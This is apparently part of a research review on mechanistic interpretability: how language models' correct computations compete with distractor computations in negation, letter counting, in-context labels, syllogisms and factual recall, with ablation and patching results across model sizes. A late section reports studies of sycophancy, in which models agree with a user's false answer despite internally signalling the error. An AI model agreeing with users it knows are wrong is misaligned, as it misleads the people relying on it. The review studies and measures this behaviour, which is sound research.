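Zhou and colleagues describe two ways a model could do T. It could promote animals in general and suppress amphibians, or it could combine "not" and "amphibian" into a representation of the negated idea, which then promotes other animals. They found signs of both in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and judged the second, which they call construction, more important.

As early as layer 4, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the model's state at the word "amphibian" whether "not" came before it. In Llama, attention layers around layer 14 then carried information about the negated phrase to the position where the model answers. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers disabled these layers.

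The logit lens showed that the layers promoted "solid" when the prompt contained "not" and "gas", and "inland" when it described something not near the ocean. Another language model found at least one token related to the negated idea among those promoted most in more than 80 per cent of prompts, and signs of suppression in a little over 30 per cent. The first figure is generous, because one match among the top ten tokens at any of nine layers was enough.

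Later feed-forward blocks seem to turn the negated idea into specific answers. For example, one feature promoted "Windows" on a prompt about operating systems that are not open source. Zhou and colleagues found interpretable features of this kind for only 8 of the roughly 20 prompts they examined by hand.

In construction, the model can get from "not amphibian" to "dog" without first working out D's answer, "frog", and rejecting it. Both tasks depend on the concept of an amphibian, but T does not need to reuse D's result.

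### Late attention that favours the plain answer

To find out why "frog" still wins so often, Zhou and colleagues disabled all the attention layers from a chosen layer upwards. They let each position attend only to itself and the first token, so the heads could no longer bring in information from the rest of the prompt. In the intact models, the last token already gives these two positions 64 to 80 per cent of its attention, so the change is probably milder than setting the heads' outputs to zero.

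| Model | Correct on negated prompts, intact | Correct with late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 45.2% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0% | 68.7% |

This is direct evidence that both computations can run on the same prompt. Where the answer changed from wrong to right, the rest of the model already supported T's answer, but late attention had outweighed it. In Llama, the harmful attention was around layer 17, just above the layers that negation depends on. Without it, accuracy on positive prompts was close to normal, so the model did not need these heads to answer "frog" when that was correct.

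The recovery was partial, since about a third of negated prompts still got wrong answers. The figures are also somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each model's best layer using the same prompts on which they measured recovery. In the remaining errors, other parts of the model may have supported D's answer, or T may have been too weak to determine the output even without the late heads.

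Zhou and colleagues also tested checkpoints from OLMo-2's pretraining. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped steeply early in training, then partially recovered and levelled off. The earlier checkpoint studies of the prize tasks did not report this pattern on negation within one network. The model was sensitive to negation from an early stage, so the decline does not mean that "not" had no effect.

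The researchers infer that the shortcut heads formed during the decline. But they reported only accuracy and sensitivity for the checkpoints, so it is unclear what happened to the heads during the recovery. The heads might have weakened, or T might have grown strong enough to override them more often.

### What changes when the answer is right

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) traced the mechanism on questions where the model handled negation correctly. For "What is not the capital of Spain?", D's answer is "Madrid", and a suitable answer is any other city. The main analysis used 1,540 pairs of plain and negated prompts for which Gemma 3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model, switched from the original answer to a suitable alternative when the prompt was negated.

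The word "not" first changed the model's state at the words that specify the type of answer, such as "the capital of", mainly in layers 8 to 11. From there and from other words, its effect reached the last position of the prompt in layers 22 to 25, where it moved the model's state in much the same direction for different questions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to the mean direction. When the researchers subtracted this direction at layer 24, the model gave the original answer in 42 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent without the subtraction.

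In later layers, some heads then attended less to words such as "Spain", which the model uses to retrieve "Madrid". Others attended more to the words specifying the type of answer, which helped keep the answer a city. A small share of neurons in the feed-forward blocks then promoted particular alternatives, such as "Paris".

In the first change, D looks partly switched off. When the model answered correctly, one head's share of attention on words like "Spain" fell from 36.3 to 8.6 per cent, so retrieval of "Madrid" seems to have weakened without stopping. But this path had little influence on the final answer. To measure that influence, the researchers restored components to their values from the plain question and checked how far the model's preference returned towards the original answer.

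| Restored to its value from the plain question | Change in original answer's log-probability | Change in alternative's log-probability | Share of preference shift reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head's input from words like "Spain" | +0.13 | −0.03 | 0.8% |
| Outputs of five heads | +3.44 | −2.34 | 21.4% |
| 256 neurons | +4.05 | −2.47 | 24.7% |
| The five heads and 256 neurons | +4.94 | −4.55 | 35.2% |

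Restoring both sets brought back the original answer in 56 per cent of cases. Restoring random sets of the same size reversed only about 2 per cent of the shift. The selected components therefore account for a substantial part of the successful answers, but well under half of the measured shift.

The neurons may do more to suppress "Madrid" than to promote "Paris". When the researchers doubled the change that "not" caused in the neurons, the log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.26 and that of the alternative fell by 1.06. If the neurons oppose an answer that other components support, this is override. But they might have supported "Madrid" on the plain question and stopped supporting it on the negated one, which would be closer to switching off.

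The restoration tests cannot show whether D's support was withdrawn or outweighed. Copying values from the plain question restores D's support and also removes any opposition to it, so D's answer should return in either case. The successful answers are best described as a mixture in which some retrieval is turned down and the rest of D's support is either withdrawn or outweighed.

Reuse fits these results less well. If a model worked out "Madrid" to exclude it, greater confidence in "Madrid" should help. But Yoon and colleagues found that, averaged over six open models, greater confidence in the original answer went with more repetition of it. The neurons also tended to favour the same alternatives whatever the original answer was. A model that usually falls back on "Paris" would therefore have particular trouble with "What is not the capital of France?". In 42 of the 44 combinations of model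 and dataset they compared, models changed their answer less often when the original answer was also their most common reply to negated questions of that kind.

The mechanism is less certain outside the Gemma models. Subtracting the "not" direction at layer 24 had almost no effect in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct and restored the original answer in only 12 per cent of cases in Qwen3.5-9B. Layer 24 may have been a poor choice for Llama, where the strongest effect in an exploratory search was at layer 13. In a follow-up on factual questions, removing the direction at other layers led to the original answer in 21 per cent of cases in Llama and 11 per cent in Qwen. Resetting the selected heads and neurons to their values under negation lowered these figures to 14 and 3 per cent, so these components carry some of the effect in Llama and Qwen too.

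### Weak correction or strong distractor

Failures were common even in recent models. The full benchmark contains 105,048 pairs of prompts from six datasets. Yoon and colleagues scored each model on the test-set questions it had answered correctly without negation. The eight models changed their answers in only 29 to 63 per cent of these cases, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 48 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 at 60 per cent.

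Within the Gemma 3 family, the average rate rose with size, from 39 per cent at 4 billion parameters to 47 at 12 billion and 63 at 27 billion. On PhantomWiki, a set of questions about fictional people, it followed a small U-shape, falling from 66 to 50 per cent and then rising to 70. But the three scores do not cover exactly the same cases, because the models answered different sets of plain questions correctly.

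The head that attended less to "Spain" in successful answers also did so in failures, but the drop was smaller, from 38.1 to 17.2 per cent. The difference also appeared in 150 questions that Gemma 3-12B-IT got right with some forms of negation and wrong with others. For these questions, the head gave the relevant words 8.5 per cent of its attention in successes and 16.2 per cent in failures. The original answer was the same in both groups, so the difference probably reflects how strongly each form of negation affected the model.

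Yoon and colleagues then strengthened the correction in 606 failures. When they removed the information that five attention heads took from words like "Spain", the model still repeated its original answer 94.9 per cent of the time. Doubling the change in the 256 neurons reduced repetition to 58.6 per cent, and combining the two interventions reduced it to 57.6 per cent. In the other three models they examined, repetition under the combined intervention was between 54 and 67 per cent. T's computation was therefore active in many failures but too weak to determine the answer.

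The two negation studies agree on this point, and both find that models promote an alternative as well as reducing support for the original answer. Zhou and colleagues attribute T's loss to separate late heads that promote D's answer, while Yoon and colleagues attribute it to a correction that is too weak or favours the wrong alternative. In the earlier two-answer illustration, where t is the support for T's answer and d the support for D's, the first explanation is that d is too large and the second is that t is too small. Both can be true, since the answer depends on the difference between t and d.

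Yoon and colleagues found no stronger support for the plain question's answer in failures than in successes. They measured how much the information that selected heads took from words like "Spain" contributed to that answer's log-probability. In Gemma 3-12B-IT, the average contribution was 0.084 for successes and 0.047 for failures, a difference small enough to be chance. The test covered only a few heads, chosen for how much negation reduced their attention to those words, so it doesn't refute Zhou and colleagues. The link between confidence and repetition remains a correlation without an established cause.

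Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues studied pretrained models choosing between two fixed answers, whereas Yoon and colleagues studied instruction-tuned models that could answer freely. Both studies include Llama-3.1-8B, but the first used only the pretrained version and the second only the instruction-tuned version.

### Training a stronger correction

If T is active but too weak, training should be able to strengthen it without removing D. Yoon and colleagues tried this with a method that exaggerates the model's own response to "not". For each question, they compute a target for the first token of the answer:

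target logits = plain logits + β × (negated logits − plain logits), with β ≥ 1.

Suppose that "Madrid" leads "Paris" by 6 logits on the plain question and by 2 on the negated one, so "not" narrows the gap by 4. The method's target is for "Paris" to lead by 6, as much as "Madrid" did on the plain question, so the gap must move by 12, which requires β = 3. Training then brings the model's answers to negated questions closer to this target and penalises changes to its answers to plain ones.

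After training on one dataset, PopQA, Gemma 3-12B-IT changed its answers to 97 per cent of that dataset's negated test questions, up from 58 per cent. On the five other datasets, the rate rose from 47 to 85 per cent. Accuracy on plain questions hardly changed, so the trained model could still do D when a question required it. Its success on negated questions must therefore come from overriding D, switching it off or reusing it, not from losing the ability. Yoon and colleagues did not repeat their attention measurements on the trained model, which might have distinguished between these possibilities.

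Ordinary fine-tuning on alternative answers reached almost the same rates, 97 and 87 per cent, but on PopQA the model was usually giving a stock reply. Its most common negated answer rose from 9 to 92 per cent of all negated answers. When the original answer was also the model's usual negated reply, the model changed its answer in only 19 per cent of cases, down from 34 before training. The other method raised that figure to 40 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore made the failure worse on inputs where the stock reply was wrong, despite the high overall score.

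### Letter counts that do not reach the answer

Models give the wrong answer much more often when counting letters. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on questions such as how many times "p" occurs in "apple". The right answers were evenly divided between 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would be right about 33 per cent of the time, and the models' accuracy was close to that. Most Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

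The models nevertheless contained information about the count. In most layers, probes at the last token of the word recovered the count with more than 80 per cent accuracy, including for words outside the probes' training data. This held whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy was consistently below 80 per cent at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, so some of the information did not reach that point.

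The study attributes much of the remaining failure to the last two layers. It used the logit lens to measure the gap between the probabilities of the model's final answer and the correct count. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention widened the gap by about 9 percentage points, its feed-forward block by 8 and the previous layer's feed-forward block by 4. In Llama-3.2-3B, almost the whole effect came from the last feed-forward block.

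These readings came from about 100 prompts that the models had answered wrongly. The gap on such prompts has to favour the wrong answer by the final layer, so some widening in the late layers is unsurprising. A component that always promotes "1" would also seem to suppress the right answer on these prompts, although it would help whenever the right answer was 1. Distinguishing a component that opposes the correct count from one with a fixed preference requires readings from correctly answered prompts.

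Some of that evidence comes from activation patching. The researchers selected prompts on which the correct count had a higher logit than the average of its two rivals. They then changed the word or the letter and copied internal values from the original prompt into the new run. Copying the output of one head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B weakened the preference for the correct count by roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the difference between the two prompts. The head therefore seems to work against the correct count even on prompts where that count has the higher logit. However, the researchers did not ablate the suppressing components to see whether accuracy would improve.

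This case fits the distractor account less well than negation does. Answering "1" regardless of the word is a fixed preference, not an easier version of counting, and the Llama models' evenly spread answers don't suggest a particular distractor task. The failure also had not faded at the sizes tested, since models with 7 to 9 billion parameters showed the same pattern, and most instruction-tuned ones were correct only about 40 per cent of the time.

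### Wrong labels copied from the prompt

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) did ablate the late components in an earlier study, *Overthinking the Truth*. They gave models up to 40 labelled examples followed by a new text to classify. In one condition they changed the labels consistently, so in a two-way task every positive review was labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive". Here T is classifying the new text by its meaning, and D is following the wrong labels in the prompt.

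With 40 examples, the wrong labels reduced the accuracy of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, by 28 percentage points compared with correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J increasingly chose the wrong label that the prompt's pattern implied as the number of examples grew, which is what we would expect if D's answer was determining the output.

The logit lens showed that accuracy in the early layers was similar with correct and incorrect examples, then diverged sharply. In GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on almost every dataset. With wrong labels, GPT-J's answers were more accurate after 16 layers than after all 28 on every dataset but one. Halawi and colleagues call this overthinking.

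They then disabled either the attention heads or the feed-forward blocks in the later layers. The table gives average accuracy over 14 datasets.

| Model | Wrong labels, intact | Wrong labels, late heads disabled | Wrong labels, late feed-forward blocks disabled | Correct labels, intact | Correct labels, late heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 54.2% | 54.1% |
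| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 65.5% | 64.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 61.7% | 60.9% |

In GPT-J, disabling the late heads raised accuracy by ten points with wrong labels and lowered it by only one point with correct labels. The gain is therefore unlikely to be a general effect of damaging the model. It was smaller in GPT2-XL and absent in GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three models at 20 billion parameters.

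Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to what they call false induction heads, which attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and copy them. Removing five of these heads, about 1 per cent of the model's attention heads, reduced the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect examples by an average of 38.9 per cent. Much of the gap remained, but some of it may not come from copying, because correct examples can also help the model understand the task.

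Whether this copying is a flaw depends on the task. On Redefine, the prize task in which a prompt gives a symbol an unusual meaning, a model has to follow the prompt rather than what it learned in training. Heads that make GPT-J mislabel a review might be useful there. A larger model could benefit from keeping such heads and limiting when they act, but the study found no sign that overthinking depended on model size.

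### Evidence from correct answers

The ablations of late attention show most clearly that T and D can both be active on one prompt, but only on prompts where D outweighed T. They cannot establish that D is also active when the model answers correctly. On those prompts, the model might override D, or D might hardly run.

The successful answers that Yoon and colleagues examined come closest to testing this, and they suggest that D is weakened but still active. Models may succeed mainly where D was weak to begin with, since they repeated their original answers less often when they were less confident in them. Attention measurements on the plain questions provide some evidence against this. The head gave words like "Spain" 36.3 per cent of its attention in cases that later succeeded and 38.1 per cent in those that failed, so D started at a similar level, at least in that head.

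A more decisive test would be to also ablate D when the model correctly answers "Paris", by removing what the retrieval heads still take from "Spain". The lead of "Paris" over "Madrid" should then grow under override and shrink under reuse. Yoon and colleagues reported this intervention only for failures, where it slightly reduced repetition. That small effect suggests override rather than reuse, but only on prompts where the override failed.

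Zhou and colleagues also started some of their patching experiments from correct answers, but they intervened on the attention that carries negation, not on the late heads that favour D's answer. Disabling those heads on prompts the model answers correctly would show whether they still favour "frog" when the model outputs "dog".

Even a clear result on such prompts would come from models that fail on many similar questions. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated their original answers in about 52 and 40 per cent of cases, so the failure has not yet faded in either model. Outside researchers also cannot inspect their internals. A better test would compare an open model that answers negated questions almost perfectly with a smaller one from the same family that still fails.

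## Circuits compared across model sizes

The closest comparison uses syllogisms rather than negation. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) worked out how GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters) completes prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They then looked for the same circuit in smaller and larger models. Their main set of 90 prompts uses random capital letters as terms, so the model can't rely on prior knowledge of them.

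The intended task, T, is to combine the two premises and answer C. The distractor task, D, is to repeat the first premise and answer B. The researchers measured

logit(C) − logit(B),

and counted an answer as correct when this difference was above zero, so a model with no preference would score about 50 per cent. B is a milder error than "dog" in the beagle question. It follows from the premises, since the first one states it, but it ignores the second.

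### From B to C in GPT-2 medium

Kim and colleagues used activation patching with two kinds of altered prompt. In one, they replaced the second B with a new letter, as in "All A are B. All D are C", which breaks the link between the premises and makes B the right answer. They patched activations from the original prompt into this one and found which components depend on the link. In the other, they replaced every letter and found where information about each letter travels.

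The table gives the main attention heads in the circuit. The first number is the layer and the second is the head. Numbering starts from zero, so the model's 24 layers run from 0 to 23.

| Step | Heads | What the heads do | Answer favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 9.9, 11.1, 12.1 | Carry B from the first premise to the end of the prompt | B |
| Duplication | 5.8, 6.1, 6.15, 7.2 | Match the second B with the first | Neither directly |
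| Suppression | 11.10 | Write a signal against B at the position of C | C |
| Delivery | 14.14, 15.14, 18.12 | Carry information from the position of C to the end of the prompt | C |

The repetition heads behave like induction heads that match two words instead of one. They find the earlier "A are" and promote the letter that came after it.

Head 11.10 acts at C, the first letter position where the whole pattern of the premises is available to the model. It attends most to the second B, though that position gets only about 15 per cent of its attention on average. The researchers calculated from the head's weights how attending to each of the 26 letters would change the logits of all 26. The head strongly lowered the logit of whichever letter it attended to.

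At the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, information favouring B starts to arrive around layer 10 and information favouring C around layer 14. This order helps to distinguish an override from a switch. Head 11.10 writes its signal at the position of C, and the first delivery head that could bring it to the end of the prompt is in layer 14. By then, heads 9.9, 11.1 and 12.1 have already added their support for B. Unless weaker heads deliver the signal sooner, the suppression can't have stopped these three heads from running and can only counteract what they added. Two later heads, 17.2 and 23.10, also favour B, and 23.10 is in the last layer.

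GPT-2 medium therefore seems to override D, and Kim and colleagues describe the circuit as a form of internal error correction. But they averaged their measurements over a set of prompts, and the model preferred C on only 67 per cent of them. The repetition heads may be less active on the prompts the model gets right.

### What the ablations establish

Kim and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the outputs of attention heads with their averages. When they removed the circuit's heads one by one, starting with the last layers, C's lead over B shrank. When they kept the circuit and removed all the other heads, the lead returned to its original level. The results were similar when they used numbers instead of letters or wrote "Each" instead of "All".

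The circuit is therefore necessary and sufficient for the answer, but it contains some heads that promote C and others that promote B. If the override account is right, removing head 11.10 alone should bring B back, and removing only the repetition heads should increase C's lead. The study reports ablations of growing groups of heads, so it does not test either prediction cleanly. The patching results support the first prediction, because restoring head 11.10's output moved the model's preference towards C.

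With real words, the circuit was still necessary, but it was sufficient only when the premises were true, as in "All men are humans. All humans are mortal." When they were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond", keeping only the circuit did not restore the model's performance, so other heads must contribute. To test for the influence of world knowledge, the researchers changed the subject of the syllogism, "pilots", which should make no difference to the choice between "blond" and "people". This hardly changed the right answer's average lead when the terms were letters, but with words it reduced the lead by 0.66 logits, about three times the original lead. The effect varied widely between prompts.

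In the false-premise example, D's answer is also the true one, since pilots are people. What the model learned in training could therefore strengthen D in that example, but when the prompt uses letters, D depends only on the prompt's text.

Kim and colleagues found the circuit using one form of syllogism, then tested it on the 14 other forms that are valid whatever the terms mean. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four forms on which GPT-2 medium scored at least 60 per cent.

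The scores for the 15 forms also allow a rough check of D's influence. In eight of them, the first premise has A as its subject, so the model can repeat that premise after "A are". In the other seven, the first premise is of the type "Some B are A", so the repetition heads have nothing to copy. The model averages 29 per cent accuracy on the first group and 53 per cent on the second. One would expect this gap if repetition pulls the model towards B, although the forms also differ in other ways, such as whether they contain "no" or "not".

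### Smaller and larger models

Over the letter prompts and the two sets of word prompts, GPT-2 medium's average accuracy was 439 per cent higher than that of GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the small model must have averaged below 19 per cent, which means it preferred B on most prompts. In that respect it resembles the mid-sized models on the prize tasks, and the improvement in GPT-2 medium resembles the start of a recovery.

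The small model already showed a similar pattern of suppression, but the information reaching the end of the prompt favoured B. If the pattern reflects the same mechanism, both models contain D but differ in the balance between suppression and repetition.

The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 large and XL, though the contributions of individual heads were harder to separate there. GPT-2 XL did worse than smaller versions on letters but better on words. Kim and colleagues suggest that world knowledge has more influence in larger models.

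They also tested three other model families. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each model preferred C.

| Model | Letters | True premises | False premises | Suppression pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 19 | 2 | 2 | Erratic |
| Pythia-160M | 0 | 12 | 21 | Erratic |
| Pythia-410M | 99 | 40 | 51 | Like GPT-2 medium |
| Pythia-1B | 30 | 31 | 43 | Like GPT-2 medium |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100 | 81 | 70 | Like GPT-2 medium |
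| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100 | 96 | 90 | Acts at the end of the prompt |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 99 | 90 | Acts at the end of the prompt |

On letters, accuracy in the Pythia family falls from 19 per cent to zero, jumps to 99 and then drops to 30, so the family doesn't show a lasting recovery. With 90 prompts, the drop from 99 to 30 is far too large to be chance. Both Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B show the suppression pattern, so its presence doesn't guarantee the right answer. Override can explain this, because a modest change in the relative strength of two competing computations can reverse the answer. Alternatively, the pattern may leave out whatever determines the answer in these models.

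The two smallest Pythia models strongly preferred B, but their activation patterns were too unstable to reveal a circuit, so it is unknown whether repetition heads like those in GPT-2 medium cause their errors. This gap is serious because showing that a flawed computation persists requires first finding it in the model that fails.

Llama and Qwen answer every letter prompt correctly, but the study includes no smaller member of either family that fails. These families may never have had the failure that partly faded with scale in the GPT-2 family.

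The circuit matches are also open to doubt. Kim and colleagues assumed from the start that core mechanisms persist across sizes, and they chose each suppression head in the other families by hand. Because circuits are hard to match between models, researchers who search this way are more likely to find a counterpart than to conclude that there is none.

Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M would suit a stricter test because, on letters, Pythia-160M always chooses B and Pythia-410M almost always chooses C. A researcher could look for repetition heads in both models and then ablate them in the larger one. C's lead should grow if Pythia-410M overrides D and stay the same if it has switched D off.

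### Recalled facts against facts in the prompt

In the syllogisms, both answers come from the prompt. In other studies, an answer from the prompt conflicts with one the model learned in training. The flawed answer is the memorised one on Redefine, but it is usually the one copied from the prompt when the prompt contains a plain falsehood.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the country's capital. They produced 62,992 prompts by pairing 248 countries and territories with one another's capitals. They counted how often a model answered with the capital in the prompt ("London") or the one it had memorised ("Warsaw").

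Among Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, larger ones gave the memorised answer more often. This preference appeared first for countries common in the training data and extended to rarer ones as size increased. This fits the theory of Huang and colleagues, in which extra width goes to progressively rarer features. Models were also less likely to repeat a false capital if it was a common name, such as Beijing, than a rare one, such as Palikir.

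To find the source of the preference, the researchers measured how much each of the 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4B added to the logits of the two cities. One head in layer 15 consistently added more to the logit of the memorised answer. The researchers then multiplied this head's value vectors, which hold the information it passes on, by −0.7. This raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 26 to 86 per cent and lowered the share of memorised answers from 43 to 4 per cent.

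The larger model could therefore still copy the city from the prompt, even though it more often gave the memorised one. But the negative multiplier made the head push against "Warsaw", which is a stronger intervention than disabling the head, and later heads could also have responded to the change. The result does not rule out that copying had been partly switched off in the larger model.

Shifting the model's preference towards memorised answers was harder. Strengthening the same head raised their share only from 43 to 50 per cent. Yu and colleagues suggest that adjusting attention may not be enough because feed-forward blocks store much of the model's factual knowledge.

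The head also had a narrow role, mainly promoting geographical words. The same adjustment failed on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements about many subjects, where it made both memorised answers and answers from the prompt less frequent and invalid answers more frequent. A head that determines whether the model answers London or Warsaw may therefore play no part in whether it answers Apple or Google.

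### Facts that win by suppressing a copy

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, tested models on false versions of CounterFact statements, with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". For each model, they used 10,000 statements that it completed correctly without the false version in the prompt. GPT-2 small gave the real fact, such as "Apple", on 4 per cent of the prompts, and Pythia-6.9B did so on 30 per cent.

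The prompt is an instruction to redefine, so "Google" is the intended answer and recalling "Apple" is the distractor. The larger model does worse, as larger models did on the prize task Redefine. The comparison therefore covers sizes at which the failure is growing. Ortu and colleagues mention that a U-shaped curve might appear in larger models, but they did not test any.

The logit lens showed support for both answers rising through the layers of GPT-2 small, with "Google" ahead after the fifth. The most influential heads all attended to the word "Google", including those that favoured "Apple". Some copied it, while one head in layer 10 and another in layer 11 lowered its logit. Those two accounted for almost 70 per cent of the attention heads' total contribution in favour of the factual answer, "Apple". They gave "Apple" no particular support, so it gained mainly from the lower logit for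 "Google".

Ablating the two heads reduced the share of factual answers from 4.13 to 0.65 per cent. Multiplying their attention to "Google" by five raised the share to about 50 per cent. Three heads played a similar role in Pythia-6.9B, and strengthening their attention in the same way raised that model's share from 30 to about 50 per cent.

This is a functional counterpart in a model almost 60 times as large and from a different family. In both models, heads that copy the answer from the prompt work against heads that suppress it. It is unclear whether the larger model recalls the fact more often because its suppression is stronger, its recall is better or its copying is weaker. If a still larger model recovered on such prompts, it might do so by weakening the suppression, and the computation that yields "Apple" could then remain as strong as before.

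### Do the heads suppress errors or copies?

The heads that Ortu and colleagues found might suppress "Google" because it is false, or they might suppress any word that the model is about to copy. Both explanations predict the same result when the prompt contains a falsehood, but they predict different results when it contains the truth, as in "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Heads that respond to errors should not lower the logit of "Apple", but heads that suppress copying in general should.

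*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison and found evidence that the attention heads suppress copying in general. Strengthening the heads could also suppress correct facts. The heads' behaviour also seemed to depend little on the instruction. Replacing "Redefine" with phrases such as "Repeat" or "Pretend the following is true" left the important heads in GPT-2 small favouring the same answers, with only limited changes in strength.

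They reproduced most of the earlier results. One small difference was that in GPT-2 small, the share of factual answers peaked when they multiplied the attention by ten, not five. Past the peak, the model increasingly gave neither answer. This limits what the intervention can show, because a large enough increase in attention disrupts the model instead of changing which of the two answers it favors.

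If these heads are general copy suppressors, a model can override D without any component that identifies D's answer as wrong. Head 11.10 in the syllogism circuit may work similarly, since it lowers the logit of whichever letter it attends to. Finding such a head in a larger model is weak evidence that D is active there, because the head might be useful for ordinary text and present whether or not there is a particular distractor to suppress.

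Campregher and colleagues also found that the heads' effects depend on the subject matter, more so in the larger model. A large model might suppress copied place names with one set of heads and copied company names with another. It could then handle D differently from topic to topic.

### Sycophancy from 2 to 70 billion parameters

These circuit studies stop at 6.9 billion parameters. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) covers a much wider range of model sizes. It studies sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. The prompts state an answer to a trivia question and ask, "Am I correct?"

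Pandey used the logit lens on three instruction-tuned models to measure how strongly each layer's state favoured one reply over its opposite. The table shows the difference between the average for trials in which the model correctly disagreed with a wrong user and the average for trials in which it agreed.

| Model | Largest difference | Difference at the last layer | Excess of the largest over the last |
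|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20.12, at layer 19 of 26 | 8.87 | 127% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.60, at layer 30 of 32 | 3.49 | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.86, at layer 80 of 80 | 1.86 | 0% |

Pandey interprets the peaks in the two smaller models as a sign that these models register the user's error before later layers override it. The 70-billion-parameter model has no peak before the last layer, which Pandey attributes to competition spread over many components.

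Even on this interpretation, the overridden signal is the correct one. The peaks are meant to explain how agreeing with the user, the flawed behaviour, overrides it. They don't show what happens to the tendency to agree when the model answers correctly. The models also differ in training data and methods as well as size, since they come from three companies. In Mistral-7B, the peak is only two layers from the end, so it hardly marks a separate middle stage.

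Pandey's interpretation is uncertain because the measure compares two groups of trials and does not track the sycophantic ones separately. Suppose the score measures support for correcting the user in two hypothetical models.

| Invented model | Score in a middle layer: disagreed / agreed | Difference | Score in the last layer: disagreed / agreed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First favours correcting the user, then overrides this when it agrees | 3 / 3 | 0 | 3 / −3 | 6 |
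| Favours its final reply throughout, but less strongly by the end | 6 / −6 | 12 | 3 / −3 | 6 |

The difference grows towards the end in the model with an override, as in Llama-3.1-70B, and peaks early in the model without one, as in Gemma-2-2B. Other numbers could produce a peak even with an override, so the results are compatible with Pandey's account but do not establish it. Separate curves for the sycophantic trials would be more informative, because they would show whether the model's state ever favoured correcting the user.

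The method could also miss an override in the 70-billion-parameter model. The lens reads the state after each layer, so it shows only the net effect when some components in a layer support the correction and others oppose it. A gradual competition over dozens of layers might never give the losing answer a clear lead. In most of the model's layers, the difference between the two groups was close to zero.

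Pandey's interventions give a reason to take this possibility seriously. The study identified attention heads that respond to false statements, whether the statements appear alone or as a user's belief. Setting 13 of these heads to zero in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 per cent, while accuracy at judging isolated statements stayed at about 70 per cent. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the outputs of 57 such heads with their averages had no clear effect, but removing the direction in the residual stream that distinguishes wrong opinions from right ones raised sycophancy by 10.5 percentage points. The signal still influenced the larger model's answers, even though the model did not depend on those heads.

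A comparison with Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta made from the same pretrained model with different later training, bears more directly on what happens to D. Sycophancy fell from 39 per cent in the older version to 3.5 per cent in the newer one. The 72 heads most important for sycophancy and the 72 most important for judging isolated statements had 57 heads in common in the older version and 51 in the newer one. Removing the direction raised sycophancy by 27 points in the newer version, more than in the older one.

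The newer model can therefore still be made to agree with wrong users, as one would expect if it overrides a tendency to agree. But removing the direction also removes information the model needs. If the model can no longer tell that the user is wrong, it may agree only because it treats the opinion as correct. To show that a separate tendency to agree was active and outweighed, an experimenter would have to find the components behind it and ablate them while leaving the error signal intact. The two versions are also the same size, so the improvement came from further training, not scale.

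## Do faded failures return under pressure or on changed inputs?

In Pandey's sycophancy study, removing a direction from a model's internal state made it agree more often with users who were wrong. An old failure could also return in ordinary use if the conditions are harder than in the original test or the inputs are less familiar.

Pressure makes the same question harder to answer. A model may have less room to reason before it answers, reason for much longer than it needs to, be given a long or cluttered prompt, or run at reduced numerical precision. Changed inputs alter the question itself, through rare wording, unfamiliar content or a new condition in a famous problem. What happened to D determines which of these changes should bring back the distractor's answer.

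| Fate of D | D's answer should win again when | It should not win when |
|---|---|---|
| Overridden | T's support weakens, or the prompt gives D a stronger cue | T and D weaken in proportion |
| Switched off | The model misreads the input as one that calls for D | T weakens but the model still reads the input correctly |
| Reused | D runs but the model skips the step that corrects its result | D itself fails, which scatters the errors |
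| Absent | New training teaches the model to do D | Only the prompt or the reasoning length changes |

The same kind of pressure can favor either D or T. Cutting the reasoning short may leave out the step that corrects D, or it may cut off D if D is the longer computation. Clutter may hide the condition that calls for T or the familiar phrase that triggers D. Reduced precision disturbs both T and D, so an experimenter would learn little from it without comparing the full and compressed models question by question and counting how many of the new errors match D's answer.

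### Longer reasoning and clutter

In Gema and colleagues' tests, longer reasoning rarely brought back the failures from the Inverse Scaling Prize. This doesn't show that the flawed computation is gone, because extra reasoning may strengthen the correct computation more than the flawed one.

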